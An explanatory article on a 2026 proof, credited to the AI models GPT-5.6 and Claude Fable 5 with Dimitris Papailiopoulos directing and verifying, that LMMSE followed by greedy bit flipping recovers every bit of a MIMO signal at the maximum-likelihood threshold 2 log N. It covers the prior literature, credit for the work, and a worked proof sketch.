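# How GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 helped prove and check a MIMO detection result

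## The detection problem and what was known before August 2026

In August 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor on leave at Microsoft Research, announced a proof that a fast, well-known method for decoding a wireless signal recovers the whole message at the same signal strength as an exhaustive search of all possible messages. Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, found the proof.

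Multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) radio links use many antennas at both ends. The transmitting antennas all send at once, so each receiving antenna picks up a blend of everything they sent, plus noise. MIMO detection is the problem of using these noisy blends to work out what each antenna sent, when the way the channel blends the signals is known.

### The channel and the cost of a guess

Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold*, works with a stripped-down version in which N bits go in and N numbers come out:

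y = √(ρ/N) · Hx* + w

Here x* is the message, a list of N bits, each written as +1 or −1. H is the channel, an N-by-N table whose entries are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The noise w is a list of N more such numbers, and y is the received signal. The receiver's task is to recover x* from y, H and ρ.

The quantity ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Each entry of Hx* is a sum of N independent terms of variance one, so it has variance N, and the factor √(ρ/N) rescales that variance to ρ. The noise has variance one, so ρ is the ratio of average signal power to noise power in each received number. Engineers usually quote the SNR in decibels, as 10 log₁₀ ρ, so doubling it adds about 3 dB.

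For any candidate message x, the receiver can calculate what would have arrived without noise and compare it with what did arrive. The sum of the squared differences is the least-squares cost:

f(x) = ‖y − √(ρ/N) · Hx‖²

Maximum-likelihood (ML) detection chooses the candidate x with the smallest misfit f(x). With Gaussian noise, the probability of receiving y after sending x is proportional to e^(−f(x)/2), so this candidate makes the received signal most probable. If all messages are equally likely beforehand, no other detector gets the whole message right more often.

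In a made-up case with two bits, the channel, after scaling, has rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). The message (+1, −1) would arrive as (1, 2) without noise, but noise turns this into (1.3, 1.8). The squared distance between the received signal and the noiseless signal for (+1, −1) is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. For (+1, +1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), the squared distances are 6.13, 19.73 and 21.73, so ML detection picks the right message by a wide margin.

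Two bits give four candidates, and N bits give 2^N. For N = 1,000 that is about 10^301, far too many to try. Exhaustive search is therefore impractical for a large receiver, but it serves as a benchmark for what the data allow.

Success in this problem means exact block recovery, where the detector gets all N bits right. A detector that gets 99.9% of a million bits right still makes a thousand errors, so it fails. Practical systems add error-correcting codes that can repair such errors, and with coding they can communicate at an SNR that stays constant as N grows. Papailiopoulos deliberately leaves out codes and asks about uncoded bits.

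Verdú (1989), in *Computational complexity of optimum multiuser detection*, proved that finding the candidate with the smallest squared error is NP-hard. Multiuser detection, in which several users share one channel, leads to the same least-squares problem. A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N. If an NP-hard problem had one, so would a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists think that is impossible.

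NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and a problem can be NP-hard even if almost all of its instances are easy. Verdú's result covers arbitrary channels and received signals, including ones contrived to make detection hard. In the random setting, the channel is drawn from a Gaussian distribution and the received signal comes from an actual message with noise added. Verdú's result therefore left open whether a polynomial-time detector could recover the entire message sent over a random channel, with probability approaching one as N grows, at the same SNR at which exhaustive ML detection starts to succeed.

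### Where exhaustive search starts to work

To find that SNR, it helps to look at the wrong messages closest to the right one, x*. These are the N "one-bit neighbours", which each differ from x* in one position. If any of them fits the received signal better than x* does, ML detection returns a wrong answer.

At the true message the leftover misfit is just the noise w, so the cost is ‖w‖². Now flip bit i, and write hᵢ for the i-th column of H. Taking the bit to be +1 (the other case works the same way), the misfit becomes w + 2√(ρ/N) · hᵢ, and the cost changes by

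4(ρ/N)‖hᵢ‖² + 4√(ρ/N) · hᵢᵀw

The first term is the penalty for the wrong bit. It is about 4ρ, because the squared length of hᵢ is close to N. The second term depends on how far the noise points along the column hᵢ, and it behaves like 4√ρ · g, where g is a standard Gaussian random number. The wrong bit wins when the sum of the two terms is negative, which happens when g falls below −√ρ. Each neighbour therefore beats the truth with probability about Q(√ρ), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t, and the expected number that do so is about N · Q(√ρ).

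ML detection gets into trouble when that number reaches one or so. For large t, Q(t) is roughly e^(−t²/2) divided by t√(2π). Ignore the divisor, and N · Q(√ρ) ≈ 1 becomes N · e^(−ρ/2) ≈ 1, or

ρ ≈ 2 log N

with the natural logarithm. Keeping the divisor gives the finer estimate 2 log N − log log N plus a bounded amount. The leading term, 2 log N, is the ML threshold. It rises with N because every extra bit is one more chance for something to go wrong, and it rises slowly because Gaussian tails are so thin.

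For a message of N = 1,000 bits, the approximation gives these figures:

| SNR (ρ) | In decibels | Expected one-bit neighbours that beat the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 7.0 | 13 |
| 9.5 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 13.8 (2 log N) | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| 27.6 (4 log N) | 14.4 | 0.00007 |

The expected count passes one at an SNR of 9.5, well short of 13.8, because 2 log N is only the leading term as N grows and the smaller terms still matter at this size. At exactly 2 log N, the expected count goes to zero slowly, at a rate of about 1/√(log N).

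### From sphere decoding to box relaxation

In 2001, it seemed that ML detection itself might take little computation on random channels. The sphere decoder, an exact method, searches only the candidates inside a ball around the received signal. Hassibi and Vikalo (2001), in *On the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, derived a formula for its expected running time, averaged over the channel and the noise. Over a wide range of noise levels, the expected time was polynomial, often growing more slowly than N³. They concluded that ML decoding, which engineers had thought intractable, could run in real time. The "25 years" in the full headline of University of Wisconsin-Madison's *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers* are counted from about this time.

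Sphere decoding has low expected complexity only at moderate sizes. In *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, Jaldén and Ottersten (2004) called the claim that this holds in general a misconception. They proved that the expected complexity grows exponentially with N at any fixed SNR. This is because the squared length of the noise is about N, so a ball with a reasonable chance of containing the true message needs a squared radius proportional to N, and the number of candidates inside it grows exponentially. Their full journal paper followed in 2005.

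The SNR at the ML threshold grows with log N rather than staying fixed, which weakens the result a little. In Papailiopoulos's notation, Jaldén and Ottersten's lower bound on the expected cost is 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1. With ρ = 2 log N, the bound is about 180,000 for N = 1,000, which a modern chip can handle easily, and more than 10^39 for N = 10,000. Both pairs of researchers were right about the sizes they had in mind, but the bound ruled out the sphere decoder as a route to a polynomial-time algorithm.

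The 2 log N scale entered this literature with *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling* (Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues, 2009), which studied a randomised method. Hansen and colleagues needed to know when ML detection succeeds, so they bounded the probability that each wrong message fits the received signal better than the right one, then added up the bounds. There are roughly N^k/k! messages with k wrong bits when k is small, and each fits better with probability at most about e^(−kρ/2). The total for each k is therefore about (N · e^(−ρ/2))^k / k!, which goes to zero under the same condition as the one-bit total. Messages with a large fraction of wrong bits contribute even less. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the ML error probability vanishes once the SNR exceeds 2 log N, though for lack of space they printed only a sketch of the proof.

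Their detector used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a large set by a random walk. The walk starts from a candidate message and repeatedly picks a bit and resets it at random, favouring the value that fits the received signal better. A "temperature" controls how strong this preference is. When the temperature is high, the walk's position soon stops depending on where it started, but it seldom reaches the best message. When the temperature is low, the walk would spend much of its time at the best message if it could get there without first getting stuck elsewhere.

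Papailiopoulos wrote his first paper on the problem in 2009, as a first-year PhD student supervised by Alex Dimakis, according to *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The paper was published the next year as *MCMC methods for integer least-squares problems* (Hassibi, Dimakis and Papailiopoulos, 2010). In it, they worked out the best temperature, meaning one at which a walk that has settled down finds the best message in polynomial time on average. They could not show that the walk settles down in polynomial time, but their simulations suggested that it does. They conjectured that the whole method runs in polynomial time if the SNR grows slightly faster than log N.

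The 2010 abstract also states that the SNR must be "at least" 2 log N plus a slowly growing term for ML errors to vanish. That reads like a proof that ML detection fails below this level. Papailiopoulos's 2026 paper proves that failure. He writes that two related papers, the 2009 one by Hansen and colleagues and a later journal follow-up, established that ML detection succeeds above the threshold but did not prove that it fails below it.

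His one other early result in the area, from 2010 with George Karystinos, was a polynomial-time ML detector for a related problem in which the receiver doesn't know the channel. It is fast only if a certain matrix keeps a fixed rank (roughly, its number of independent directions) as the message gets longer. The corresponding rank in the square problem grows with N, so the method doesn't help there.

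In a follow-up to the MCMC work, *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems*, Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues (2013) linked the speed of the walk to the presence of local minima, which are wrong messages that no single bit flip can improve. If the temperature follows the noise level, as was conventional, and the channel has local minima, the walk takes longer and longer to settle as the SNR rises. By their formula, a two-by-two Gaussian channel has a local minimum with a probability of about 15%, and in their simulations large channels always seemed to have at least one. They wrote that whether the walk settles in polynomial time "remains an open problem", and it was still open in 2026. Local minima can also trap any other method that changes one bit at a time, including greedy bit flipping, which is the second half of the detector in the new proof.

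Another approach was to solve an easier version of the problem and round the answer. The box relaxation lets each entry of x take any value between −1 and +1. Minimising the cost is then a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard software can find one quickly. The decoder then keeps only the sign of each entry. Thrampoulidis, Xu and Hassibi, in *Symbol Error Rate Performance of Box-relaxation Decoders in Massive MIMO*, calculated the fraction of bits it gets wrong at a fixed SNR. For a square channel at high SNR, this fraction is about Q(√(ρ/2)). A receiver that already knew every bit but one would get that bit wrong with probability Q(√ρ). The relaxation therefore needs twice the power to reach the same error rate.

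A formula for the fraction of wrong bits can't settle exact recovery, because the fraction can shrink to zero whether there are no errors, one error or a great many. Exact recovery also depends on how fast the noise shrinks as N grows, which a fixed-SNR analysis doesn't cover. In *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation*, Hu and Lu (2020) let the noise level change with N and showed that, near the critical level, the number of wrong bits follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare and nearly independent events. This gave them a sharp threshold for getting every bit right, which for a square channel is an SNR of 4 log N, to first order.

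The one-bit count explains the figure, because replacing Q(√ρ) with Q(√(ρ/2)) doubles the SNR at which N times this probability equals one, from 2 log N to 4 log N. At an SNR of 13.8, where ML detection of a 1,000-bit message is already fairly reliable, the box relaxation still gets about four bits wrong on average.

Hu and Lu proved that the decoder's probability of perfect recovery tends to one above 4 log N and to zero below it. Better analysis of the same decoder therefore could not have lowered the threshold to 2 log N, which required a different algorithm.

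The thresholds differ by a factor of two in SNR, so the box relaxation needs twice the signal power that ML detection does, a difference of 3 dB. Some press accounts got this wrong, including 量子位, which described the relaxation's complexity as twice the theoretical threshold. The relaxation already ran in polynomial time. Because 4 log N equals 2 log N², the SNR at which the box relaxation can handle a thousand bits is the SNR at which ML detection can handle a million.

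Semidefinite relaxation, a more elaborate convex method, had guarantees on the objective value of its answers, but none established exact recovery at an SNR of order log N on this channel. Calculations for approximate message passing (AMP), a family of iterative algorithms, suggested the same 2 log N scale but did not prove that every bit is recovered. Engineers had also used versions of bit flipping for years. As far as Papailiopoulos could find, Hu and Lu's theorem was the only earlier proof that a polynomial-time detector could recover every bit at logarithmic SNR in this model.

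### The two models

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 are general-purpose AI models, neither built for signal processing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. They returned on 1 July, about a month before Papailiopoulos announced the proof. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 a limited release at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Both companies now have stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and later that month the research group Epoch AI reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record on its combined benchmark index, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level.

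## The week of work: what each model did and what Papailiopoulos did

Papailiopoulos spent seven full days on the proof, according to a 量子位 article of 9 August 2026 that retells what he wrote about the work. This second-hand account puts the result in the previous week and gives the steps in order, but without dates. His first-hand statement in the paper is much shorter. In a footnote on the first page, he credits the two models and lists what he did himself.

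### The question he posed

Papailiopoulos gave both models a problem he had first tackled in 2009, whether a fast detector could match exhaustive ML detection. The target was the ML threshold of 2 log N, and having a definite number made it easy to tell a full answer from a weaker result. For example, a proof that some fast detector works at 3 log N would have improved on the best earlier theorem without answering the question.

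*US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem* (Sakthivel, 2026) paraphrases a post on X in which Papailiopoulos attributed the breakthrough to asking a question that few researchers still pursued and recognising that AI could help with it. The only earlier theorem on exact recovery by a fast detector at this scale, Hu and Lu's for the box relaxation, was six years old by then.

### Two proofs by different routes

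Each model quickly returned what it presented as a complete proof of exact recovery at 2 log N, but the two proofs were for different detectors.

GPT-5.6 used AMP, which works in rounds. In each round the algorithm makes a real-valued guess for every bit, pulls each guess towards +1 or −1, and works out how much of the received signal the new guesses leave unexplained. An extra correction term stops the errors of one round from feeding back into the next. On a large random channel, each guess then behaves like the true bit plus fresh Gaussian noise. If the receiver first divides the received signal by √ρ, the variance τ² of that noise follows a simple rule from one round to the next:

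new τ² = 1/ρ + (average squared error of the current guesses)

The first term is the channel noise, and the second is interference from bits that the algorithm has not yet determined. As the guesses improve, the second term nearly vanishes, leaving a variance of about 1/ρ. A bit whose true value is +1 then comes out negative with probability Q(√ρ). This is also the probability that a one-bit neighbour fits the received signal better than the true message, so the same count as before gives a threshold of 2 log N. The rule therefore gives good reason to expect AMP to work at the ML threshold.

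The standard AMP theorems hold the SNR and the number of rounds fixed while N grows, and they describe an average over all the bits. Like the fixed-SNR analysis of the box relaxation, they therefore can't rule out a few errors. According to Papailiopoulos, the most direct proof of exact recovery would also have to cover an SNR that grows with N, show that each bit's error probability shrinks faster than 1/N, and control the number of rounds if that grows too.

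Papailiopoulos writes that recent work on AMP at finite sizes makes such a proof plausible, but that he knows of no published one. If GPT-5.6's proof was sound, it established a new theorem about AMP. The proof does not appear in the paper, and the 量子位 article does not say whether anyone checked it.

Claude Fable 5 worked with a two-stage detector. The first stage, LMMSE, uses a single matrix formula to compute a real-valued guess for each bit, then keeps only the signs. The second, greedy bit flipping, changes one bit at a time, always the one that most improves the fit, until no change helps. The second stage can repair the first stage's errors as long as they affect only a small fraction of the message. 量子位 describes the combination as an old algorithm that engineers use but that nobody had rigorously proved to work.

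Papailiopoulos continued with Fable 5's proof. By the same account, he had never fully mastered the methods for analysing AMP. That is probably why he chose that proof, since he would have to vouch for whatever he published.

The choice may have made the algorithm slower. A round of AMP takes on the order of N² operations, because it mainly consists of multiplying by the channel table, while LMMSE takes on the order of N³ to solve a system of N equations. With N = 1,000, that is about a million operations per round for AMP and about a billion in total for LMMSE, so AMP would be faster if it needed only a modest number of rounds. Both take polynomial time, though, and the question required nothing faster.

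### GPT-5.6 repairs Fable 5's proof

Papailiopoulos next asked GPT-5.6 to find and fill any gaps in Fable 5's proof, and it fixed the gaps it found. 量子位 does not describe them, so it is unclear how much credit each model deserves for the proof. If they were slips in a calculation, Fable 5 had essentially proved the theorem by itself, but if whole steps were missing, GPT-5.6 did a good part of the proving.

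A proof about this detector can easily go wrong if it treats the messages the detector visits as fixed in advance. It is fairly simple to show that some bit flip would improve a single wrong message fixed in advance. But greedy bit flipping chooses each flip based on the received signal, which contains the same noise that the calculation treats as random, so it could in principle reach the unlucky messages for which the calculation fails. Papailiopoulos names this as the weak point of earlier arguments, and his paper avoids it by using bounds that hold for all the relevant wrong messages at once. Neither he nor 量子位 says whether Fable 5's first version had this gap.

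Papailiopoulos could not follow the repaired proof. 量子位 calls it a "wall of symbols", in which variables referred to chains of other variables, and the argument used tools from matrix analysis that he did not understand. One model had written the proof and the other had corrected it, but he could not yet confirm that it was correct.

### Days of simplification

For the next few days he had the two models repeatedly simplify each other's arguments. They could change anything as long as the result still held at 2 log N and he could understand the simplified argument.

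The condition was necessary because the easiest way to shorten a proof like this is to prove a weaker result. Suppose one step needs an upper bound on the probability that a particular wrong bit makes the message fit better. The sharp bound is about e^(−ρ/2). The cruder bound e^(−ρ/4) is also true and might take half a page less to derive. But summed over all N bits, it gives N · e^(−ρ/4), which goes to zero only when ρ is above 4 log N. The shorter proof would be correct but would do no better than the box relaxation did in 2020.

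Rough bounds are safe in some places, however, and part of simplifying such a proof is working out where. In the finished paper, Papailiopoulos uses them for candidate messages relatively far from the true one, in a section headed "The outer region: constant-factor bounds are enough". He keeps the sharp estimates for candidates close to the true message, where the factor of 2 in 2 log N depends on them.

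After a week, Papailiopoulos had a proof he could check by hand, and he checked it line by line himself instead of using the proof-checking program Lean. The proof is still long, at about 35 pages, including the part showing that ML detection fails at slightly lower SNR. A section near the start collects the standard inequalities, and each lemma opens with the question it answers, such as whether some wrong bit always offers progress.

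According to 量子位, the models found their proofs quickly, but making one of them readable took several of the seven days. Much of that effort depended on who was reading the proof. An expert in random matrices might have accepted the symbol-heavy version sooner, and an expert in AMP might have chosen GPT-5.6's proof from the start.

### Who gets the credit

In the footnote, Papailiopoulos says that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 proved the results in the paper and drafted the initial manuscript. He says he posed the problem, directed "several rounds of proof simplification", verified all the mathematical arguments and edited the text. He takes full responsibility for the content.

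This statement is clearer than most of the coverage. 量子位 credits the two models together in its headline, Papailiopoulos in its opening, all three in a later passage, and Papailiopoulos again in its closing lines, which describe him solving the problem that had defeated him 17 years earlier.

The footnote doesn't separate the two models' contributions. Only 量子位 reports that Fable 5 supplied the published route and GPT-5.6 repaired it, and only 量子位 mentions the AMP proof and Papailiopoulos's decision to drop it, arguably his most important mathematical choice of the week. The two accounts are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because both are based on what Papailiopoulos wrote.

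| Task | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the problem | Papailiopoulos | Papailiopoulos (footnote) |
| Choosing the algorithm | Fable 5 proposed it, and Papailiopoulos preferred it to GPT-5.6's AMP | 量子位 |
| Finding the proof | The two models, with Fable 5 supplying the published route | Papailiopoulos (footnote) for the models jointly; 量子位 for Fable 5's part |
| Repairing the proof | GPT-5.6 | 量子位 |
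| Simplifying the proof | The two models, working on each other's arguments under Papailiopoulos's direction | Papailiopoulos (footnote) for his direction; 量子位 for the method |
| Drafting the paper | The two models wrote the first manuscript, and Papailiopoulos edited it | Papailiopoulos (footnote) |
| Comparing it with the literature | Unknown who found the related work; several colleagues helped with the comparison | Papailiopoulos (acknowledgments) for the colleagues |
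| Final responsibility | Papailiopoulos | Papailiopoulos (footnote) |
| Prompts, number of runs, cost | Unknown | None |

Without the prompts, the accounts don't show how much Fable 5 contributed. If Papailiopoulos asked only whether a fast detector could reach the ML threshold, then Fable 5 chose the detector as well as finding the proof. If he suggested trying LMMSE or bit flipping, both of which any specialist would know, then the model contributed less.

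量子位 mentions only one initial proof from each model and doesn't report whether these were their first attempts. The number of attempts doesn't affect a proof's validity, but it does affect the success rate and the cost of repeating the exercise on another problem. The chronology also covers only the proof that recovery succeeds. There is no account of how the second half of the theorem, that ML detection fails at lower SNR, came about, although Papailiopoulos's footnote credits the models with all the results.

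It is also unclear who found the related literature. The paper cites more than sixty works from several fields, because the same equation is studied under several names. The equation describes many phone users sharing one channel, as well as a type of error-correcting code. Writing each −1 as 0 turns it into a regression problem, that of finding which of N possible factors affect a measurement. A theorem from any of these fields could already have proved the result.

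The models may have found some of this work, since they wrote the first draft, but people also shaped the comparison. Papailiopoulos thanks Christos Thrampoulidis, whose analysis of the box relaxation was among the closest earlier results, for discussing that method and the related literature. He also thanks three AMP specialists who commented publicly on the work, Florent Krzakala, Lenka Zdeborová and Andrea Montanari, for helping him compare it more precisely with their field. The paper cites an article that Krzakala posted on X on 9 August, the day of 量子位's report. A version of the paper was already circulating by then, so Papailiopoulos must have kept revising the text after the seven days.

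### An old detector and a single author

Some press summaries gave the impression that a new way of detecting signals appeared in August 2026. Sakthivel, drawing on a story from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, writes that researchers "found a way around the computational bottleneck" and that the models could explore the most promising possibilities instead of checking every combination. A reader might conclude that the two AI models invented a detector, or even that they do the detecting.

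The models contributed a mathematical guarantee that, on large random channels, the detector recovers every bit at the ML threshold with probability approaching one. The proof did not change how well the detector works. The detector is a short procedure made of ordinary linear algebra and comparisons, and a receiver can run it without any language model. "The detector itself is classical", Papailiopoulos writes, and engineers had studied close relatives of it since the 1990s.

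Sakthivel also promises to explain why the result "fundamentally alters the future of mobile networks". Papailiopoulos makes no such claim. His theorem concerns uncoded bits on an idealised channel, in the limit of large N.

Papailiopoulos is the paper's only author, and he lists both Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin-Madison as affiliations. The press summary kept by the university makes the work sound like a team's. It opens with "researchers" at the university saying that AI had helped with the problem, and describes the work as "led by" Papailiopoulos. It also says the models helped "develop and verify" possible solutions. GPT-5.6 did check Fable 5's proof, but Papailiopoulos did the final verification.

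Papailiopoulos's acknowledgments name twelve people, none as a contributor to the proof. Kangwook Lee, Jason D. Lee and Samet Oymak talked with him early on and encouraged him, and Jy-yong Sohn read an early draft. Mahdi Soltanolkotabi discussed AMP with him, and the difference between a guarantee for one fixed signal and one for all signals. David Tse supplied some history and stressed that the result is about uncoded bits, a limit that Papailiopoulos states on the first page of his introduction.

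The other two had worked on the problem with him at the start. Babak Hassibi, who co-authored the 2001 sphere-decoding paper and the 2010 MCMC paper, sent encouraging feedback and asked about extensions. Alex Dimakis, the third author of the 2010 paper, had discussed the problem with Papailiopoulos when he was a PhD student.

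## The two-step detector and why its first guess is nearly right

The detector starts by treating the message as N real numbers instead of N bits. It finds the list of real numbers b that minimises

‖y − √(ρ/N) · Hb‖² + ‖b‖²

The first term is the least-squares cost from before, and the second is a penalty that keeps the entries of b small. The minimum has an explicit formula, the LMMSE estimate:

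b = √(N/ρ) · (HᵀH + (N/ρ)I)⁻¹ Hᵀy

Here Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. Without the penalty, the formula would undo the channel. A random channel transmits some combinations of the bits very weakly, so undoing it magnifies the noise in those combinations. The penalty limits this magnification. The detector then replaces each entry of b with its sign, +1 or −1, counting zero as +1.

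This rounded guess is the starting point for greedy bit flipping. For each bit i of the current candidate x, the detector works out the gain, which is how much the cost would fall if that bit changed:

Δᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)

The detector flips the bit with the largest gain, updates the gains and repeats. It returns the current candidate when no gain reaches 1/N or after 4N⌈log₂ N⌉ flips, whichever comes first (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). This limit, which is 40,000 flips for N = 1,000, bounds the running time even on a channel where the search goes badly.

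The LMMSE step takes O(N³) operations, meaning at most a constant times N³, to form HᵀH and solve the system of equations. Each flip takes only O(N) operations, because the detector can calculate all N gains from the list Hᵀ(y − √(ρ/N) · Hx) and the diagonal of HᵀH, and a flip changes that list only by a multiple of one column of HᵀH. The whole search takes O(N² log N) operations. For N = 1,000, even a search that reached its limit would take tens of millions of operations, far fewer than LMMSE. Papailiopoulos counts each exact operation on real numbers as one step and makes no claim about a computer that rounds its numbers.

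*The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* (Sun, 2024) traces bit flipping to neural-network methods for restoring images, which Sun later adapted to multiuser detection. *Asymptotic Analysis of the Performance of LAS Algorithm for Large-MIMO Detection* (Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan, 2008) describes nearly the same detector as the 2026 paper. The 2008 detector starts from a linear estimate such as LMMSE, repeatedly flips whichever symbol lowers the objective function most, and stops when no flip lowers it.

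Mohammed and colleagues stated a theorem that the search's error probability converges to that of ML detection as the number of antennas grows. Their proof treats the search's output as if it were fixed in advance, a weakness that Papailiopoulos identifies in earlier arguments.

### A two-bit example

Take N = 2 and ρ = 2, so that √(ρ/N) = 1, and let H have rows (2, 2) and (0, 1). The message (1, 1) would arrive as (4, 1) without noise. Suppose the noise is (0, −3), which is unusually large and makes the first guess wrong. The received signal is then y = (4, −2).

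In the LMMSE formula, HᵀH + I has rows (5, 4) and (4, 6), and Hᵀy = (8, 6). Solving (HᵀH + I)b = Hᵀy gives b = (24/14, −2/14), or about (1.71, −0.14). Undoing the channel without the penalty would give (4, −2), which is much further from the true bits. Rounding b gives (1, −1), so the second bit is wrong.

The costs of the four possible messages are:

| Candidate | Signal without noise | Misfit | Cost |
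|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, −3) | 9 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (4, −1) | 17 |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, −3) | 25 |
| (−1, −1) | (−4, −1) | (8, −1) | 65 |

From (1, −1), flipping the first bit would raise the cost from 17 to 65, while flipping the second would lower it to 9. This reduction of 8 exceeds the minimum of 1/N = 1/2, so the detector flips the second bit and reaches (1, 1). Either flip from there would raise the cost, so the search stops at the true message after one flip, out of a maximum of eight.

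### What the theorem guarantees

Part (a) of Theorem 2.1 in Papailiopoulos's paper states that if ρ is at least 2 log N, the probability that the detector gets any bit wrong goes to zero as N grows. Writing x̂ for the detector's output:

lim (N → ∞) sup (x* ∈ {±1}ᴺ, ρ ≥ 2 log N) P(x̂ ≠ x*) = 0

The probability P is over the random channel and noise, and "sup" means the worst case over every message and every SNR of at least 2 log N. The theorem also guarantees that the detector never uses more than O(N³) operations.

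The guarantee is therefore uniform, meaning that for each N, a single bound on the failure probability holds for all 2ᴺ messages. A guarantee that held only on average over messages could hold even if the detector nearly always got a few of them wrong.

The proof only needs to consider the message made up entirely of +1s, because every message is equally hard to detect on this channel. If bit i of a message is −1, changing it to +1 and reversing the sign of every entry in column i of H leaves the received signal the same. The reversed column has the same distribution as the original, so the detection problem is just as hard as before. Repeating this for each −1 turns any message into all +1s.

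The theorem's uniformity means that failure is unlikely for whichever message the transmitter sends. A single draw of the channel and noise may still cause the detector to fail on some messages. If the failure probability were 1% for every message, the detector would fail on an average of 1% of the possible messages per draw, which is an enormous number when N is large.

The proof first shows that the rounded LMMSE guess has a small proportion of wrong bits, and then that bit flipping corrects them all.

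### From wrong bits to a trace

Suppose a bit is +1 but its LMMSE estimate rounds to −1. The estimate must then be below zero, so it is more than 1 away from the truth, and its squared error is more than 1. The same holds with the signs reversed. Adding up over all the bits gives

number of wrong bits ≤ ‖b − x*‖²

In the two-bit example, the squared error is 0.71² + 1.14², or about 1.82, and one bit is wrong. The inequality is crude because correct bits also add to the squared error, but it allows the proof to use only the total squared error, without tracking individual bits.

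To find that total, substitute the channel model into the LMMSE formula. The error is

b − x* = −Bx* + √(ρ/N) · BHᵀw, where B = (I + (ρ/N)HᵀH)⁻¹

The first term comes from the penalty, which pulls the estimate towards zero, and the second comes from the noise. For a given channel, the average squared error over the noise is

‖Bx*‖² + tr(B) − tr(B²)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Now average over the channel as well. Rotating a Gaussian channel doesn't change its distribution, so the direction of x* makes no difference, and ‖Bx*‖² has the same average as tr(B²). The two cancel, which leaves

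average of ‖b − x*‖² = average of tr(B)

The channel carries N independent combinations of the bits, some strongly and some weakly. A combination of strength λ (an eigenvalue of HᵀH/N) adds 1/(1 + ρλ) to this trace. This term is close to 0 for a strong combination and close to 1 for one that is very weak compared with the noise. The trace is therefore roughly the number of combinations lost in the noise.

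### Removing one row at a time

Raising ρ can only make the trace smaller, so it is enough to bound it at ρ = 2 log N. Each row of H belongs to one receiving antenna. Write aᵢ for row i, and B₋ᵢ for the version of B calculated without that row. Then define

qᵢ = (ρ/N) · aᵢB₋ᵢaᵢᵀ

A standard formula gives the change in an inverse matrix when one row returns, and it implies that (ρ/N) · aᵢBaᵢᵀ = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ). Since B⁻¹ is the identity plus one term for each row, taking the trace of B⁻¹B = I gives

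N = tr(B) + the sum of all the qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ)

Each qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) equals 1 − 1/(1 + qᵢ), so this rearranges to

tr(B) = 1/(1 + q₁) + 1/(1 + q₂) + … + 1/(1 + q_N)

The equation holds in the two-bit example, where q₁ = 6 and q₂ = 5/9. The right-hand side is 1/7 + 9/14 = 11/14. Calculating B directly gives diagonal entries of 6/14 and 5/14, which also sum to 11/14.

Removing the row matters because aᵢ is one of the ingredients of B, so the two are not independent. B₋ᵢ depends only on the other rows, which makes aᵢ fresh randomness. For a fresh Gaussian row, aᵢB₋ᵢaᵢᵀ has an average of tr(B₋ᵢ) and usually lies close to it. Removing one row also changes the trace by at most 1, which is negligible here. So if t stands for tr(B), every qᵢ is about (2 log N/N) · t, and the sum becomes

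t ≈ N / (1 + (2 log N/N) · t)

The unknown t appears on both sides, so this is a self-consistent equation. Substituting u = t/N, the squared error per bit, gives 2u² log N + u ≈ 1. When N is large, u is small, so the first term is close to 1 and u is about 1/√(2 log N). The total squared error t is therefore of order N/√(log N). For N = 1,000, solving the equation gives u ≈ 0.235, or a total squared error of about 235.

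Papailiopoulos uses this equation only as a guide to the right answer. For the proof he needs just an upper bound on the trace, so it is enough to show that the qᵢ are rarely too small. Let m be the average of tr(B). All the rows are equally random, so m/N is the average of 1/(1 + q₁). Two things could make q₁ small:

- The trace of B₋₁ could fall below m/2. Replacing any one row changes this trace by at most 2, and a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent inputs rarely strays far from its average. The probability is at most e^(−m²/(8N)).
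- The trace could be large enough, but a₁B₋₁a₁ᵀ could come out at less than half of it. A tail bound for Gaussian rows puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−m/32).

If neither happens, q₁ is at least m log N/(2N). If either does, 1/(1 + q₁) is still no more than 1. Together these give

m/N ≤ 1/(1 + m log N/(2N)) + e^(−m²/(8N)) + e^(−m/32)

If m is at most 4√(N log N), it is already smaller than the bound he wants. Otherwise the two exponential terms are negligible for large N, and solving the inequality gives

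m ≤ 2N/√(log N)

This is nearly three times what the self-consistent equation predicts for large N, but only the order of magnitude matters at this point in the proof.

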